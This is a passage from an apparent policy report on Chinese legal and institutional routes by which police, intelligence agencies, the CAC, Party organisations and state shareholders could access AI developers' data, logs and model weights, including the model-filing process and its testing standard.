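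These definitions are too broad to determine how a company should classify a particular file. Cory thinks the national definition of important data is so imprecise that regulators can apply it to commercial data after the fact. A 2024 national standard, GB/T 43697-2024, gives regulators a common framework for writing their catalogues. New rules on sending data abroad, though, issued the same year, require companies to identify and declare their important data but don't require them to seek a security assessment for data that no regulator has notified them about.

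Most of the text in a training corpus comes from public web pages or books, and it would be hard to argue that this is important data when anyone can collect it. The argument is stronger for images and video. According to Clifford Chance, draft rules for the car industry from May 2021 treated footage from outside a vehicle as important data if it contained faces or number plates. The draft also covered records of traffic around military zones and maps more precise than those the government publishes. A developer that trained a model on street footage from cars could easily hold all three kinds of data.

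Data licensed from hospitals, banks or power companies may also appear in those industries' catalogues. A company could acquire important data by accident, for example when an engineer at a state enterprise uploads a confidential drawing to a chatbot. The law does not mention model weights, but a regulator could in principle add them to a catalogue because they are electronic records.

Article 35 covers every class of data, so classification doesn't change what the police may demand, but it does affect what regulators learn without making a demand. Article 30 requires holders of important data to assess their risks regularly and send regulators a report on the types and amounts of data they hold and how they process it. In June 2026 the CAC, the industry ministry and the MPS issued detailed rules for these assessments. Sinocism's *Measures for Network Data Security Risk Assessment* (2026)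 provides an English translation.

The new rules took effect on 20 August. According to Huanqiu's *国家网信办等三部门联合公布《网络数据安全风险评估办法》* (2026), holders of important data must carry out an assessment every year, and regulators may inspect how they do so. The rules only encourage other companies to assess themselves every three years. A developer that classes part of its training data as important must therefore regularly account for that data to regulators, in addition to whatever it discloses when it files a model, which gives companies a good reason to classify as little as they can.

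### The duty to give technical support

A copy of the data may be of little use to officials who cannot work with it. The Cybersecurity Law addresses this with a separate duty to support them, which lawmakers kept when they amended the law in October 2025. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), the amended law took effect on 1 January 2026, with larger fines and a new article supporting AI development. The support duty, formerly Article 28, is now Article 30 in *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

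Article 30 requires network operators to give the police and state security agencies "technical support and assistance" when those agencies lawfully protect national security or investigate crimes. A network operator is anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one, which includes an AI developer. Unlike Article 35 of the Data Security Law, Article 30 has no approval requirement of its own.

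The law does not define "technical support." At a minimum, the term probably covers an engineer explaining to the police how the company stores its chat logs and how to search them. An MSS unit that obtained a model's weights from a developer could also cite Article 30 to ask for help from the developer's engineers, who know best how to run the model.

It is less clear whether officials could ask the company to create something new, such as a version of the model that no longer refuses to write malicious code. "Assistance" is broad enough that an official could argue it includes retraining. The company could reply that assistance means helping with what already exists, but it would be making that argument to the agency requesting the work.

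### The Multi-Level Protection Scheme

Chinese law also requires companies to control access to their own systems. Article 23 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to follow the Multi-Level Protection Scheme, which CSET translates as the "ranked cybersecurity protection system". The scheme sorts networks into five levels by the damage a successful attack could do. At level one, an attack would harm only individuals or organisations. At level three, it would seriously threaten social order and the public interest, or would threaten national security. At level five, it would pose an exceptionally severe danger to national security.

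Every operator must set up internal security rules and make specific people responsible for them. It must protect its network against unauthorised access, back up important data and use encryption. It must also record network activity and security incidents and keep the relevant logs for at least six months. A careful AI laboratory would want similar controls on staff access. If an engineer copies a checkpoint, a company that follows the rules should still have some record of it six months later.

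The level of a developer's systems has to be inferred. Level three seems a reasonable guess for a large chatbot service, because a leak of tens of millions of users' conversations with Doubao or DeepSeek would seriously harm the public interest. The level of the computers used for training is harder to guess. Few people outside the company rely on them directly, so the company might give them a lower level than the public service, even though they hold the most valuable checkpoints.

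Operators of critical information infrastructure, such as major telecoms, energy and finance networks, must also run background checks on security managers and other staff in key posts (Article 36). They must test their networks every year and send the results to the authorities (Article 40). The category includes "public telecommunications and information services", so the government could apply it to a very large AI service. The state would then learn about the service's staff partly through the required background checks.

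### Police inspections

The police check whether companies follow these rules. From November 2018 they did so under the *Regulations on Internet Security Supervision and Inspection by Public Security Bodies* (translated by DigiChina, 2018). The MPS has now replaced those regulations with new measures, which apply to network operators and to companies that process data or personal information. The ministry issued the measures on 6 August 2026 and they took effect on 1 October, according to *Measures for Monitoring Inspections by Public Security Authorities of Cyberspace Security* (Mok, 2026).

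The revision matters for AI companies because it brings data processing and algorithms more explicitly under police inspection, according to MLex's *China expands police cybersecurity inspections of data, algorithms under new rules* (2026). USITO's *MPS Released Measures for Cyberspace Security Supervision and Inspection* (2026), a notice from a trade body for American technology companies, adds that officers may inspect online, remotely or on site. They may also scan for vulnerabilities and run penetration tests, which are attempts to break into a system to find its weak points.

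Under the Ministry of Public Security's consultation draft of the measures, *公安机关网络空间安全监督检查办法*, police would inspect every network at level three or above on site every year. At least two officers would attend, with police identification and a written notice from a police authority at county level or higher. They could enter offices and machine rooms, question the head of the company or its security managers, check that protective measures work, and read and copy information related to the inspection. The officers and someone from the company would then sign a record of the visit. The final version of the measures may differ on some points.

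The draft also contains a checklist. Officers would check whether the company keeps user registration details and logs, whether it has registered its protection level and undergone the required assessment, and how it manages the security of its recommendation algorithms. They would also check whether it gives the police lawful technical support on national security, terrorism and crime, so an inspection could put pressure on a company that had resisted a request for help.

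Police may copy only information that relates to the inspection. That would naturally include lists of staff accounts, access policies and samples of logs. Copying the model weights would be hard to justify, because an officer can confirm that a company protects a file without copying it. Article 35 would be a stronger basis for obtaining the weights.

The draft would let police at city level or above remotely test a company's systems for weaknesses, after telling it the time and scope of the test, and hire private security firms to help. A successful test would produce a description of how to get into the systems. Officers and contractors would have to keep this description confidential, use it only to protect cyberspace security, and not share it with any other organisation or individual. Article 32 of the Cybersecurity Law already imposes a similar limit on regulators' use of information,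 and Article 74 provides for discipline when they break it.

These limits conflict with the duty of state organs to cooperate with the intelligence agencies, and none of the laws specifies which takes precedence if the MSS asks the police for an inspection report on an AI laboratory. The MPS also has its own intelligence units, so a report might reach an intelligence officer without leaving the ministry.

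### What officials learn from an inspection

Through inspections, the state could learn much about a developer's personnel controls that customers and foreign governments do not know. Inspectors who examined the right systems would learn who manages access, which logs exist and how long the company keeps them. An official would then know which employee to approach and how long a trace of any copying would last.

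A tender from the cyberspace office of Shanghai's Party committee (中共上海市委网络安全和信息化委员会办公室) shows how inspections build up this kind of knowledge. In *全市网络安全专项检查采购需求*, the office sought a contractor to inspect about 30 organisations by 15 October 2026. The contractor was to examine how each one organises and staffs its security, where it stores data, and how it protects personal information and important data. It would keep the original inspection records and scan reports, but could not publish the results or give them to unrelated bodies.

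The tender does not name the 30 organisations, so it is not evidence that an AI developer was among them. It does show a Party office using a private contractor to gather information about companies' internal security and keeping the findings from the public. The contractor's engineers would learn the same information, which gives an intelligence service another group of people to recruit from.

Even so, inspectors may know less than these powers suggest. The draft's checklist does not mention model weights or checkpoints. An officer following it might confirm that a company has an access policy and adequate logs for its chatbot, and leave without asking who can access the training cluster. The draft would assign inspections to the police where the company operates, starting at county level, and few local officers are likely to know how valuable an unreleased checkpoint is. The police therefore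 probably know more about how a developer protects its public service than about how it protects its best model.

### Ordinary policing or unchecked power

Other governments also compel companies to hand over records for criminal investigations, and many inspect the security of important networks. The restriction on foreign courts has a parallel in the EU's data protection law, which limits how companies may transfer personal data in response to foreign court orders. On paper, Article 35 has restraints that the National Intelligence Law's duty to help lacks, because the agency must have a purpose the article names and must obtain approval before it requests data.

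Cory rejects this comparison because American companies, unlike Chinese ones, can have an independent court review a demand and can publish reports on the requests they receive. He describes Chinese data law as a system in which "the obligations run one way", with a growing number of rules for companies and no equally strong rules binding the state.

Cory is right about enforcement but goes slightly too far in describing the legal texts. Article 38 of the Data Security Law tells state organs to collect only what their duties require and to keep trade secrets and personal information confidential, and Article 47 of the Cybersecurity Law imposes a similar duty of secrecy. But the usual penalty for an official who ignores these rules is discipline by the state. The company cannot enforce them, and in most cases would never learn that an official had broken them.

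The disagreement matters more for an unreleased model than for a fraud suspect's chat log. Police who take a chat log in a fraud investigation may have to use it as evidence, so the suspect could learn they have it. A request for a model checkpoint on national security grounds need not ever lead to a trial. The approval might be the only official record of the request, and the law does not require the agency to show it to outsiders.

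## Filing a model with the Cyberspace Administration

A developer that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has to give the CAC, the internet regulator that is also a Party body, documents about it and let officials test it before launch. This is the main form of regulatory access to AI models in China. It means the CAC can often wait for companies to come forward, while the police and the MSS have to approach a company when they want its data.

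### Two filing systems

Algorithm filing came first, under rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what a user sees next. The rules took effect in March 2022 and require providers to submit details through a CAC website within ten working days of starting a service. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. Because the filing deadline falls after launch, Bit Wise infers in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that the drafters wanted a simple record of products, not a licence. In January 2023, further rules extended algorithm filing to "deep synthesis", meaning text, images, voices and video made by AI.

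*Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) lists what a Chinese company must submit. The company supplies its business licence and its legal representative's identity document. It also names one employee as responsible for the algorithm and supplies that person's identity document and proof of employment. It must then submit a self-assessment report on the algorithm's data sources, architecture, logic and safeguards, along with details of the product, including its monthly active users.

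The review mostly checks that the paperwork is complete. The state still gains a named person at each company who answers for the algorithm, whom officials can later ask about it. By November 2025 the register held 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organisations, and about 87% of the entries concerned generative AI. Pi and colleagues counted 33 entries for Tencent, 23 for ByteDance and two for DeepSeek.

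The generative AI filing is based on the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), available in English in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. The CAC issued the measures with six other bodies, including the police ministry, in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. Article 17 requires some providers to carry out a security assessment and complete the algorithm filing that already existed, but it does not mention a second filing system.

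Lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC's older filing procedure is largely a formality, while under the new one the authorities test the model repeatedly. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for the offline parts of the new procedure, in which companies consult the local CAC office and go through tests. One lawyer told Bit Wise that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later." As a result, no published rule sets what officials may ask a company for during the tests, or when they must stop.

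Apps that only call another company's filed model through an API go through a lighter step called registration, which provincial offices of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) handle. The CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports that 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps or functions had completed registration by 31 October 2026. Neither total counts models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out.

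Developers had filed 346 generative AI services with the CAC by March 2025, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025), and DeepSeek was already on the list. The total reached 748 by the end of that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). In September and October 2026 the CAC approved 133 more, or about two a day. At that pace, officials are unlikely to study each model closely. In 2024, when the total was far smaller, a lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was already struggling to keep up and was considering reserving the full procedure for high-risk models.

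### One chatbot's application

The filing duty in Article 17 covers services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The rules do not define either phrase, but Pi and colleagues find that in practice the duty covers every AI service open to the Chinese public, including image generators and APIs. A hypothetical Hangzhou start-up that wanted to open its own chatbot to the public would therefore have to file.

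A company can avoid the full procedure if its app directly uses a model that someone else has filed. *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a guide from a company that helps foreign firms enter the Chinese market, explains that such an app only needs registration, while full filing applies to models a company has developed, fine-tuned or hosted itself.

The start-up completes the algorithm filing online. The generative AI filing comes next, but the lawyers Bit Wise interviewed disagreed about who starts it. Some thought the company applies, and others thought the CAC always initiates it after the algorithm filing.

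The start-up then prepares its documents. Bit Wise lists five attachments: the start-up's report on its own security assessment, the user agreement, the rules its data labellers follow, the keywords it blocks, and the questions it used to test the model. The state has published technical guidelines for these attachments. The documents describe fairly fully how the company controls what its chatbot writes, but contain much less about how it built the underlying model.

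Next, the start-up creates test accounts for the provincial cyberspace office. Testers log in, question the chatbot and read its answers. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced this work to other institutions, but could not identify them. No official source explains what the testers ask, but every insider Bit Wise spoke to agreed that the testers focus on content.

If the testers dislike some answers, the start-up fine-tunes the model and the testers try it again. One lawyer said a company cannot really fail, because it can always adjust the model and resubmit. Some companies may repeat this process for a long time, but outsiders cannot tell how many because the CAC publishes only successful filings.

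The national office makes the final announcement, but the provincial office's role before that is unclear. Some of Bit Wise's sources said provincial offices run their own tests, while others said they only pass documents to Beijing. Practice may vary by province.

Scholars disagree about whether this procedure amounts to a licence. Bit Wise cites Angela Huyue Zhang, who reported lawyers' observation that many firms now only register their assessments with local CAC offices. It contrasts her account with that of Matt Sheehan, who concluded that regulators made registration something like licensing by not accepting it until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise's own findings favour Sheehan's view, since officials get access before launch and can keep a product offline. Pi and colleagues also classify the system as requiring approval before market entry.

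If officials can delay a start-up's launch without a deadline or a written refusal, the start-up has a strong reason to answer questions that go beyond the five attachments. No public source records an official using the delay to obtain something unrelated to the filing, but a company would probably not disclose this.

Once the CAC approves the chatbot, its name and filing number appear on the public list. Pi and colleagues note that the CAC publishes approvals as downloadable documents with brief descriptions but no technical detail. The start-up must display the model's name and number prominently in its app.

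After launch, the developer must report changes to its filed information within ten working days and assess the model again after important updates. Article 14 of the Interim Measures also requires it to report illegal content to the authorities. If it finds a user breaking the law with the chatbot, it must keep the records and report that too. Article 14 does not specify whether such a report must include the user's name or conversations.

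Developers must also report serious incidents. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a law-firm review of 2025, describes CAC rules that give most network operators four hours to report a larger cybersecurity incident to the provincial office. Separate guidance for generative AI calls for an immediate report of some large data leaks, such as those affecting more than 10,000 users. The CAC could therefore learn that an employee has stolen chat records before the company's customers do. It is less clear whether the theft of a model checkpoint would have to be reported.

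A developer that skips the filing risks losing access to the market. According to Mondaq, a national campaign in 2025 targeted unfiled models and checked how companies managed their training data. The law firm Merits & Tree reports in a July 2026 digest that the first phase of a newer campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules.

### The numbers in the national standard

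The documents and tests follow a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" means the standard is recommended, not compulsory, but Pi and colleagues call it the de facto benchmark for filing. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English version. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, given how fast Chinese companies release new models.

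The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern political and social content, such as inciting subversion, harming the national image or spreading false information. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five cover commercial violations such as infringing copyright, and seven cover harm to other people's rights, including their privacy. The last two, inaccuracy and unreliability, apply only to sensitive uses such as medical advice.

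| What the developer prepares or tests | Threshold |
| --- | --- |
| List of blocked keywords | At least 10,000, updated weekly |
| Questions for testing the model's output | At least 2,000, updated monthly |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500, updated monthly |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500, updated monthly |
| Output test | At least 1,000 questions checked by hand and 1,000 by software; 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
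| Refusal test | At least 300 questions from each refusal bank; at least 95% refused in one, at most 5% in the other |
| Training data checked by hand | At least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images; 96% acceptable |
| Training data checked by software | At least 10% of each type; 98% acceptable |

A chatbot passes the output test if it gives no more than 100 bad answers out of 1,000. In the refusal test, with 300 questions the model should refuse and 300 it should answer, it must refuse at least 285 of the former and may refuse no more than 15 of the latter.

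The questions a model should answer include at least 20 on each of several topics, including China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs". The model has to discuss these subjects acceptably, so a developer cannot pass by making it refuse everything political.

The keyword list must also include at least 200 keywords for each political and social risk and at least 100 for each form of discrimination. These minimums add up to only 2,500, so the developer chooses most of the list. A regulator who collected many companies' lists could compare what each had decided to block.

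Before collecting training data, the developer samples each source, such as a website or a purchased dataset, and must exclude it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". This phrase mainly refers to the risks in the first four groups, so a site could be excluded for having many copyright violations as well as for banned political material. The developer samples each source again after collection and must not train on any that fail.

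The main text of the standard sets the 5% limit for data sources and the 90% pass rate for output. The other figures come from an appendix of reference assessment methods, so a developer could in theory justify a different method. Few developers are likely to try if the regulator treats the appendix as the normal test.

GB/T 45654, which supports filing, testing and evaluation, refers readers to two companion standards for more detail on training data and labelling. GB/T 45652 sets security specifications for pre-training and fine-tuning data, and GB/T 45674 covers data labelling.

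DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, MiniMax and a research institute of the police ministry helped draft GB/T 45654. Companies that file models therefore had a say in the test, and at least one part of the security apparatus knows in detail what the test records.

The standard requires developers to assign data labelling and review to different people within each task. They must also separate the computers used for training from those that run the public service, physically or by network controls, to prevent leaks and improper access. That separation could stop an engineer who maintains the chatbot from reaching unreleased checkpoints. But the standard has no rule on who may copy a model's weights and doesn't require a second approval for copying them, so a company could pass with loose controls on its best model.

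### Inspections under the Interim Measures

Article 19 of the Interim Measures lets officials go beyond the filing. Providers must cooperate when the "relevant departments in charge" inspect generative AI services. On request, they must explain where their training data came from, what types it includes, how they labelled it, and how their algorithms work. They must also provide "necessary technical, data, and other supports and assistance".

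AGORA's English text of Article 19 includes "models" among the things a company must explain. This looks like a mistranslation of the Chinese word for "scale", because the rest of the list describes training data. If so, the company must explain how much data it used, and Article 19 does not specifically require it to disclose the model.

Several agencies can rely on Article 19. Article 16 gives supervisory duties to the departments for internet information, planning, education, science, industry, policing, broadcasting and publishing. The police could therefore ask about training data under these rules as well as under their own inspection measures. The MSS is not listed, though the wording ("departments such as") doesn't expressly exclude it.

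The phrase "necessary technical, data, and other supports" is the broadest part of the article. An inspector who suspected a company of training on banned material could reasonably ask for samples of the data. A request for a copy of the weights would be harder to justify, as it would be in a police inspection. But the article does not forbid such a request or provide for an outside body to judge what is necessary.

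Those who take part in assessments and inspections must in turn keep state secrets, trade secrets, personal privacy and personal information confidential, and must not leak or "unlawfully provide" them. This protects a company against an inspector who sells its documents to a competitor. But state organs' duty to help the intelligence agencies could override this rule, as it could for police inspection reports.

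If a company breaks the Interim Measures and no higher law specifies a penalty, officials can warn it, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or if the case is serious.

### What reaches the regulator

Published rules and the lawyers' accounts together give a reasonable picture of what the CAC holds on a typical chatbot.

| Item | Does it reach the CAC? | How outsiders know |
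| --- | --- | --- |
| Company details and a named employee | Yes | Published filing rules |
| Self-assessment, user agreement, labelling rules, blocked keywords, test questions | Yes | Lawyers' accounts and published guidance |
| Description of training data | Yes, in the filing and in more detail during an inspection | Published rules |
| Ability to question the model before launch | Yes | Interviews with lawyers in 2024 |
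| Reports of illegal content and illegal use | Yes, when the company finds them | Interim Measures |
| Model weights | No public evidence | No published filing requirement includes them |
| Full training corpus | No public evidence; inspectors could ask for samples | Interim Measures |
| Internal logs | No public evidence of routine transfer; an assessor may read some | National standard |

State access to a company's internal logs and records is the least certain part of the filing process. Under the standard's reference methods, an assessor reads the company's security audits, training records, monitoring logs and backup logs. If the company trains on users' messages, the assessor samples at least 1,000 items, or 10% of the total, and checks that the users gave permission. The assessor uses the company's own records for these checks, and the filing includes a report on the results.

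AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024), the forerunner of the national standard, allows a provider to assess itself or hire an outside agency. The provider submits the report when it files. From a self-assessment, the CAC learns that the logs exist and that the company found them satisfactory. If the provider hires an agency, an outside firm has also read some of the logs. The national standard offers the same methods to regulators as a reference, so an official could carry out these checks in person, but how often that happens is unknown.

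An official with a test account can't fine-tune the chatbot, remove its refusals or run it after the company closes the account. Access before launch is mainly a temporary advantage, because anyone in China can question the same chatbot once it launches.

Testers may not see the model's raw answers. The standard applies the 90% pass rate to the model's output before any filter changes it. A company's own assessor can test that unfiltered output, but an official using an ordinary test account would see only the filtered answers. The interviews do not show which kind of account the provincial offices receive.

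Officials may also learn less from the documents than their volume suggests. Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can verify submissions in such detail, and they acknowledge that outsiders cannot see how the checking works. Bit Wise's interviews took place when the CAC had approved fewer than 200 services, and the lawyers said the procedures changed from one quarter to the next. Their description of test accounts and repeated rounds is still the best available, but the CAC may work differently by late 2026.

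### Models that never need a filing

The Interim Measures do not apply to companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The April 2023 draft did not have this exemption. *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* (Zou and Zhang, 2025) reports that the drafters narrowed the scope after public consultation, as part of a shift towards supporting the industry.

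A laboratory can therefore train a model, test it and use it internally for years without filing it. This applies to unreleased checkpoints and versions without safety training. If Moonshot kept an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1 Pro for its own research, it would have to file only the version in its public chatbot with the CAC.

Sabio advises that tools used only by a company's own staff generally do not require filing. However, insiders told Bit Wise that officials interpret "public-facing" broadly and sometimes apply it to products meant only for business customers.

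The tests also do not measure dangerous abilities, since none of the 31 risks is skill at hacking or designing weapons. The 2024 forerunner included a request that developers pay attention to AI that might write malware, help make biological or chemical weapons, or copy itself, but the 2025 standard does not. The CAC could therefore have a complete file on a developer and still not know that the developer's laboratory had a model that was exceptionally good at hacking.

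An inspector might still learn of an internal model indirectly. A filed model's training records could refer to its earlier versions, and an engineer explaining how the algorithms work might mention a teacher model that the public never sees. Internal models are exempt only from the Interim Measures, so the police can still request a checkpoint under Article 35 of the Data Security Law, and the proposed export rules might require companies to disclose more.

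### Content control and the standing relationship

The CAC most likely designed the filing system to control what chatbots tell the Chinese public. Zou and Zhang find a consistent focus on information content across China's AI rules, and Bit Wise's insiders agree. The standard's keywords, question banks and refusal tests fit this view closely, since they all measure what a model writes. If the CAC had designed the system to collect models for espionage, it would have asked for weights and measured useful capabilities, and it probably wouldn't have exempted internal research.

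Whatever its purpose, the filing system also seems to create a lasting relationship between the CAC and AI providers. Bit Wise reports that the CAC appears to stay in contact with providers after launch, much as it does with social media platforms. Pi and colleagues, who do not discuss espionage, show how easily the authorities can add to the register. The authorities began with recommendation algorithms, extended the register to generative AI, and in 2025 linked it to the rules on labelling AI content. The CAC's list for September and October 2026 includes three services that run on phones and one that imitates human interaction.

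Both arguments can be right, because the first is about why the CAC built the system and the second is about what officials could later do with it. The evidence for the first is strong. For the second, outsiders can document the contact and the expansion of the register, but no public source shows the register being used for intelligence or the CAC handing a developer's file to the MSS.

An intelligence officer who obtained a company's filing could learn who is responsible for the algorithm, where the training data came from and which subjects the company had trained the model to avoid. The officer could then ask for a particular dataset by name. An experienced CAC official might also know the company's compliance staff well enough to ask informally whether a stronger model was on the way.

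The register would become much more useful to an intelligence agency if the CAC began to test models' capabilities as well as their output. Officials would then routinely learn which company had the best model for finding software flaws. The warning about malware in the 2024 document shows that people drafting these rules had already considered such abilities. A regulator concerned only with safety would have good reasons to add those tests.

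## Party organisations and state shareholders

Police, intelligence officers and regulators approach an AI company from outside, while a Party organisation or a state shareholder has a standing presence inside it. A Party organisation exists because some employees are Party members, and a state shareholder gains its position by investing. A company can have either without the other.

### When a company must have a Party organisation

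Article 30 of the Communist Party's constitution, in the English text published by China Daily (2023), requires every enterprise with three or more full Party members to form a Party organisation. This is a branch, a general branch or a committee, depending on the number of members, and a higher Party body must approve it. The members elect its leaders for terms of three to five years. Article 31 requires them to report the election of a secretary to the higher body for approval, so the secretary has a superior outside the company.

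Article 18 of the National People's Congress' *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), in force since July 2024, supports the Party's rule. It provides for Party organisations in companies and requires each company to give them the "necessary conditions" for their activities. Von Carnap (2025), in *Private Enterprise under Xiconomics*, traces the compulsory form of this duty to a 2005 amendment.

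The law does not define "necessary conditions", but the phrase most naturally covers meeting rooms, some working time and money. Since 2014, Party rules have let companies book these costs as management expenses. Article 17 uses the same phrase for trade unions, and it would be odd to read it there as a right to open confidential files. The law applies only to companies established in China, so it does not cover a parent company registered in the Cayman Islands.

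A Party organisation's role depends on who owns the company. In private firms, Article 33 of the Party constitution requires it to carry out Party policy, oversee the firm's compliance with the law, lead the trade union and the Communist Youth League, and promote the firm's "healthy development". It gets no vote on business decisions. In state-owned enterprises, the same article requires the Party committee to discuss and decide major issues.

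Article 170 of the Company Law likewise gives the Party organisation a leading role in "state-invested companies", which Article 168 limits to companies that the state wholly owns or controls. A 1% state stake does not meet that test, nor does a minority holding spread among many agencies.

### Party secretaries in state-owned and private firms

Zeng (2026), in *From Party Policy to Law*, interviewed lawyers who work in or for state-owned companies and concludes that Party organisations have in practice replaced boards of directors as the highest decision-making bodies there. Some members of these organisations hold no post in the company, so the legal duties of directors do not bind them. Beck and Brødsgaard (2022), in *Corporate Governance with Chinese Characteristics*, interviewed managers, officials and academics and also found that the Party dominates decision procedures and appointments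 in state-owned companies.

Private firms look different. In September 2023, researchers interviewed managers at four private companies in Guangdong province, in southern China, and the managers' answers varied widely.

CVTE, an electronics manufacturer, had about 1,700 Party members among 6,000 employees. The members elected the Party secretary, who was also the company's chief strategic resources officer. On the Party committee, the human resources manager handled personnel matters and the director of risk control handled Party discipline. NetEase, an internet company listed in New York and Hong Kong, had 1,331 Party members among 30,000 staff, and its Party secretary was one of twelve vice-presidents. At both companies, the chief executive and the directors did not sit on the Party committee.

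The Party organisations at the two smaller firms did little. The chief executive of Lion TCR, a biotechnology company with about 180 staff, called the Party organisation's function symbolic. At a family-owned tourism group, the Party secretary was the director of arts and decorations, and the organisation mainly held study sessions and events.

A NetEase executive told the researchers that the Party organisation had no influence on commercial decisions. It did influence content. Around two Party congresses, the Party committee guided a team that checked the company's news pages and made more than 200 suggestions about news and advertising. A Party secretary at a private internet company therefore seems to have most influence over what the public reads, which is what the Party cares about most.

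These accounts may understate the Party's role. Managers were talking to foreign academics about a sensitive subject, and a company with American shareholders has good reason to play that role down. Four firms in one of China's more liberal provinces can't represent the whole country, and none of them is among the eight AI developers discussed here.

If an AI laboratory had an arrangement like CVTE's, its director of risk control might well read the logs that record who copied a checkpoint. Anyone in that job would have the same access, but the Party post would add a duty to report to someone outside the company.

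### What researchers have measured

In a campaign that began in 2015, the Party leadership told state-owned companies to write the Party into their charters, the documents that set out how a company is run. The state later issued ten model clauses. Some were symbolic, some gave the Party a role in decisions, and some covered appointments. Nobody asked private firms to adopt the clauses, so researchers could use adoption to measure how far those firms conform.

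Lin and Milhaupt (2021), in *Party Building or Noisy Signaling*, examined the charters of China's listed companies from 2015 to 2018. About 10% of the state-owned firms had not made the required party-building amendments, while nearly 6% of the private firms had amended their charters voluntarily. Private firms were more likely to do this if their directors or chief executive had political connections, and they mostly chose the symbolic clauses. Lin and Milhaupt interpret this as a way to signal loyalty without giving the Party a formal role in running the company.

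The practice then spread quickly, and by 2022 about half of listed private companies mentioned the Party in their charters. Roughly 82% of those used only the standard sentence, which repeats the duty in the Company Law, so about 9% of all listed private companies had charters that gave the Party more than the law did.

Charters are a poor guide to the Party's role inside a firm. CVTE had an active Party committee from 2018 and seventeen branches under it, but it did not amend its charter until 2022, and then added only the standard sentence. Overlap between Party and company posts is a better measure. One study of listed companies found that 58.4% of private firms had at least one member of the Party organisation on the board of directors, the supervisory board or the management team.

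Von Carnap puts average coverage by party organisations above 90% across sectors, and reports expert estimates of close to 100% in the technology industry. Such figures include many organisations that do almost nothing.

CNAS's *Against Atrophy* (2019) includes accounts from foreign companies in China of Party representatives demanding a say in layoffs and promotions. These demands do not show that the representatives made the decisions, and the companies were foreign, but an official with influence over promotions at an AI laboratory could help a cooperative engineer get a job with access to the model weights.

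All of this research covers charters, posts, meetings and personnel. It does not examine what Party secretaries tell higher Party bodies, so it cannot show how often they pass on company information.

### Party organisations at the AI developers

Alibaba's Party presence is the best documented. Von Carnap reports that by 2018 the company had about 200 Party organisations with more than 7,000 members. He also gives ByteDance and Tencent as examples of companies with Party structures, and notes that ByteDance resisted at first. A claim that ByteDance's Party committee had special access to data is part of the ByteDance case.

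His examples are all large, established companies and include none of the five start-ups. The rules alone make it very likely that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu have Party organisations, since each probably employs at least three Party members. This is even likelier for Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua, a state university with a strong Party presence. However, this is an inference from a legal threshold, and it does not identify the Party secretaries or their other jobs, which largely determine what they can see.

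Founders do not seem to be the usual link between the Party and their companies. *Built and Owned* (2026), a report by WireScreen, an American company that sells data on Chinese firms, uses a February 2025 list of 52 leading figures in Chinese AI. Only seven were marked as Party members, of whom one was a chief executive and the rest were officials and laboratory directors. Membership is not always public, so the number may be higher. If a founder is not a member, someone else in the company must be the Party secretary, and that person may not know what the founder knows.

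### Special management shares

A special management share, or golden share, gives the state unusual rights for a very small investment. Britain used golden shares in the 1980s to keep a veto over companies it had privatised. China has used its own version since 2013, mainly in internet companies.

Von Carnap describes the arrangement in enough detail to follow it step by step:

1. The company and the authorities agree on a small stake, often in a Chinese subsidiary that holds important licences or runs a popular service.
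2. A state investment vehicle takes the stake, such as the China Internet Investment Fund or a company beneath it. A ministry rarely holds the shares itself.
3. The agreement attaches special rights to the shares. These may include appointing a director, vetoing certain decisions or controlling content.
4. The CAC typically exercises those rights, even though its name is not on the shares.

ByteDance is one of von Carnap's confirmed cases. The state's stake is in Beijing Douyin Information Service, a subsidiary in China. Press reports in 2021 put it at 1%, with one of the three seats on the subsidiary's board. The other two directors can outvote the state's on ordinary matters, so the state's influence depends on any veto in the agreement and on its director's link to the CAC. Von Carnap says the details of these agreements are often murky, and outsiders cannot assume that ByteDance's includes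 every right on his list.

A company that gives a state shareholder rights over content may also gain access to the publishing and media licences that an online platform needs, which helps to explain why a profitable company would accept such a shareholder.

The director would probably see budgets, large purchases of computing power, major product launches and legal disputes in board papers, and might learn that the company was training a new model. The papers would not contain the model's weights. If another ByteDance company holds the Doubao models, a director of the Douyin subsidiary would have no formal right to see papers about them.

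Article 181 of the Company Law also forbids directors from unlawfully disclosing company secrets. This offers little protection against a director the state appointed to keep itself informed, because that director could argue that reporting to the CAC was lawful. If the MSS asked for the information, the duty to cooperate with intelligence work would strengthen that argument.

Von Carnap also lists confirmed golden shares at a Tencent subsidiary and two Alibaba companies, but none at the five start-ups. He thinks there are few in total and that the state uses them mainly to control the data and content of the most influential internet companies. The filing system reflects the same concern with content, and the state could also take golden shares in companies whose chatbots have tens of millions of users.

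### State money in the start-ups

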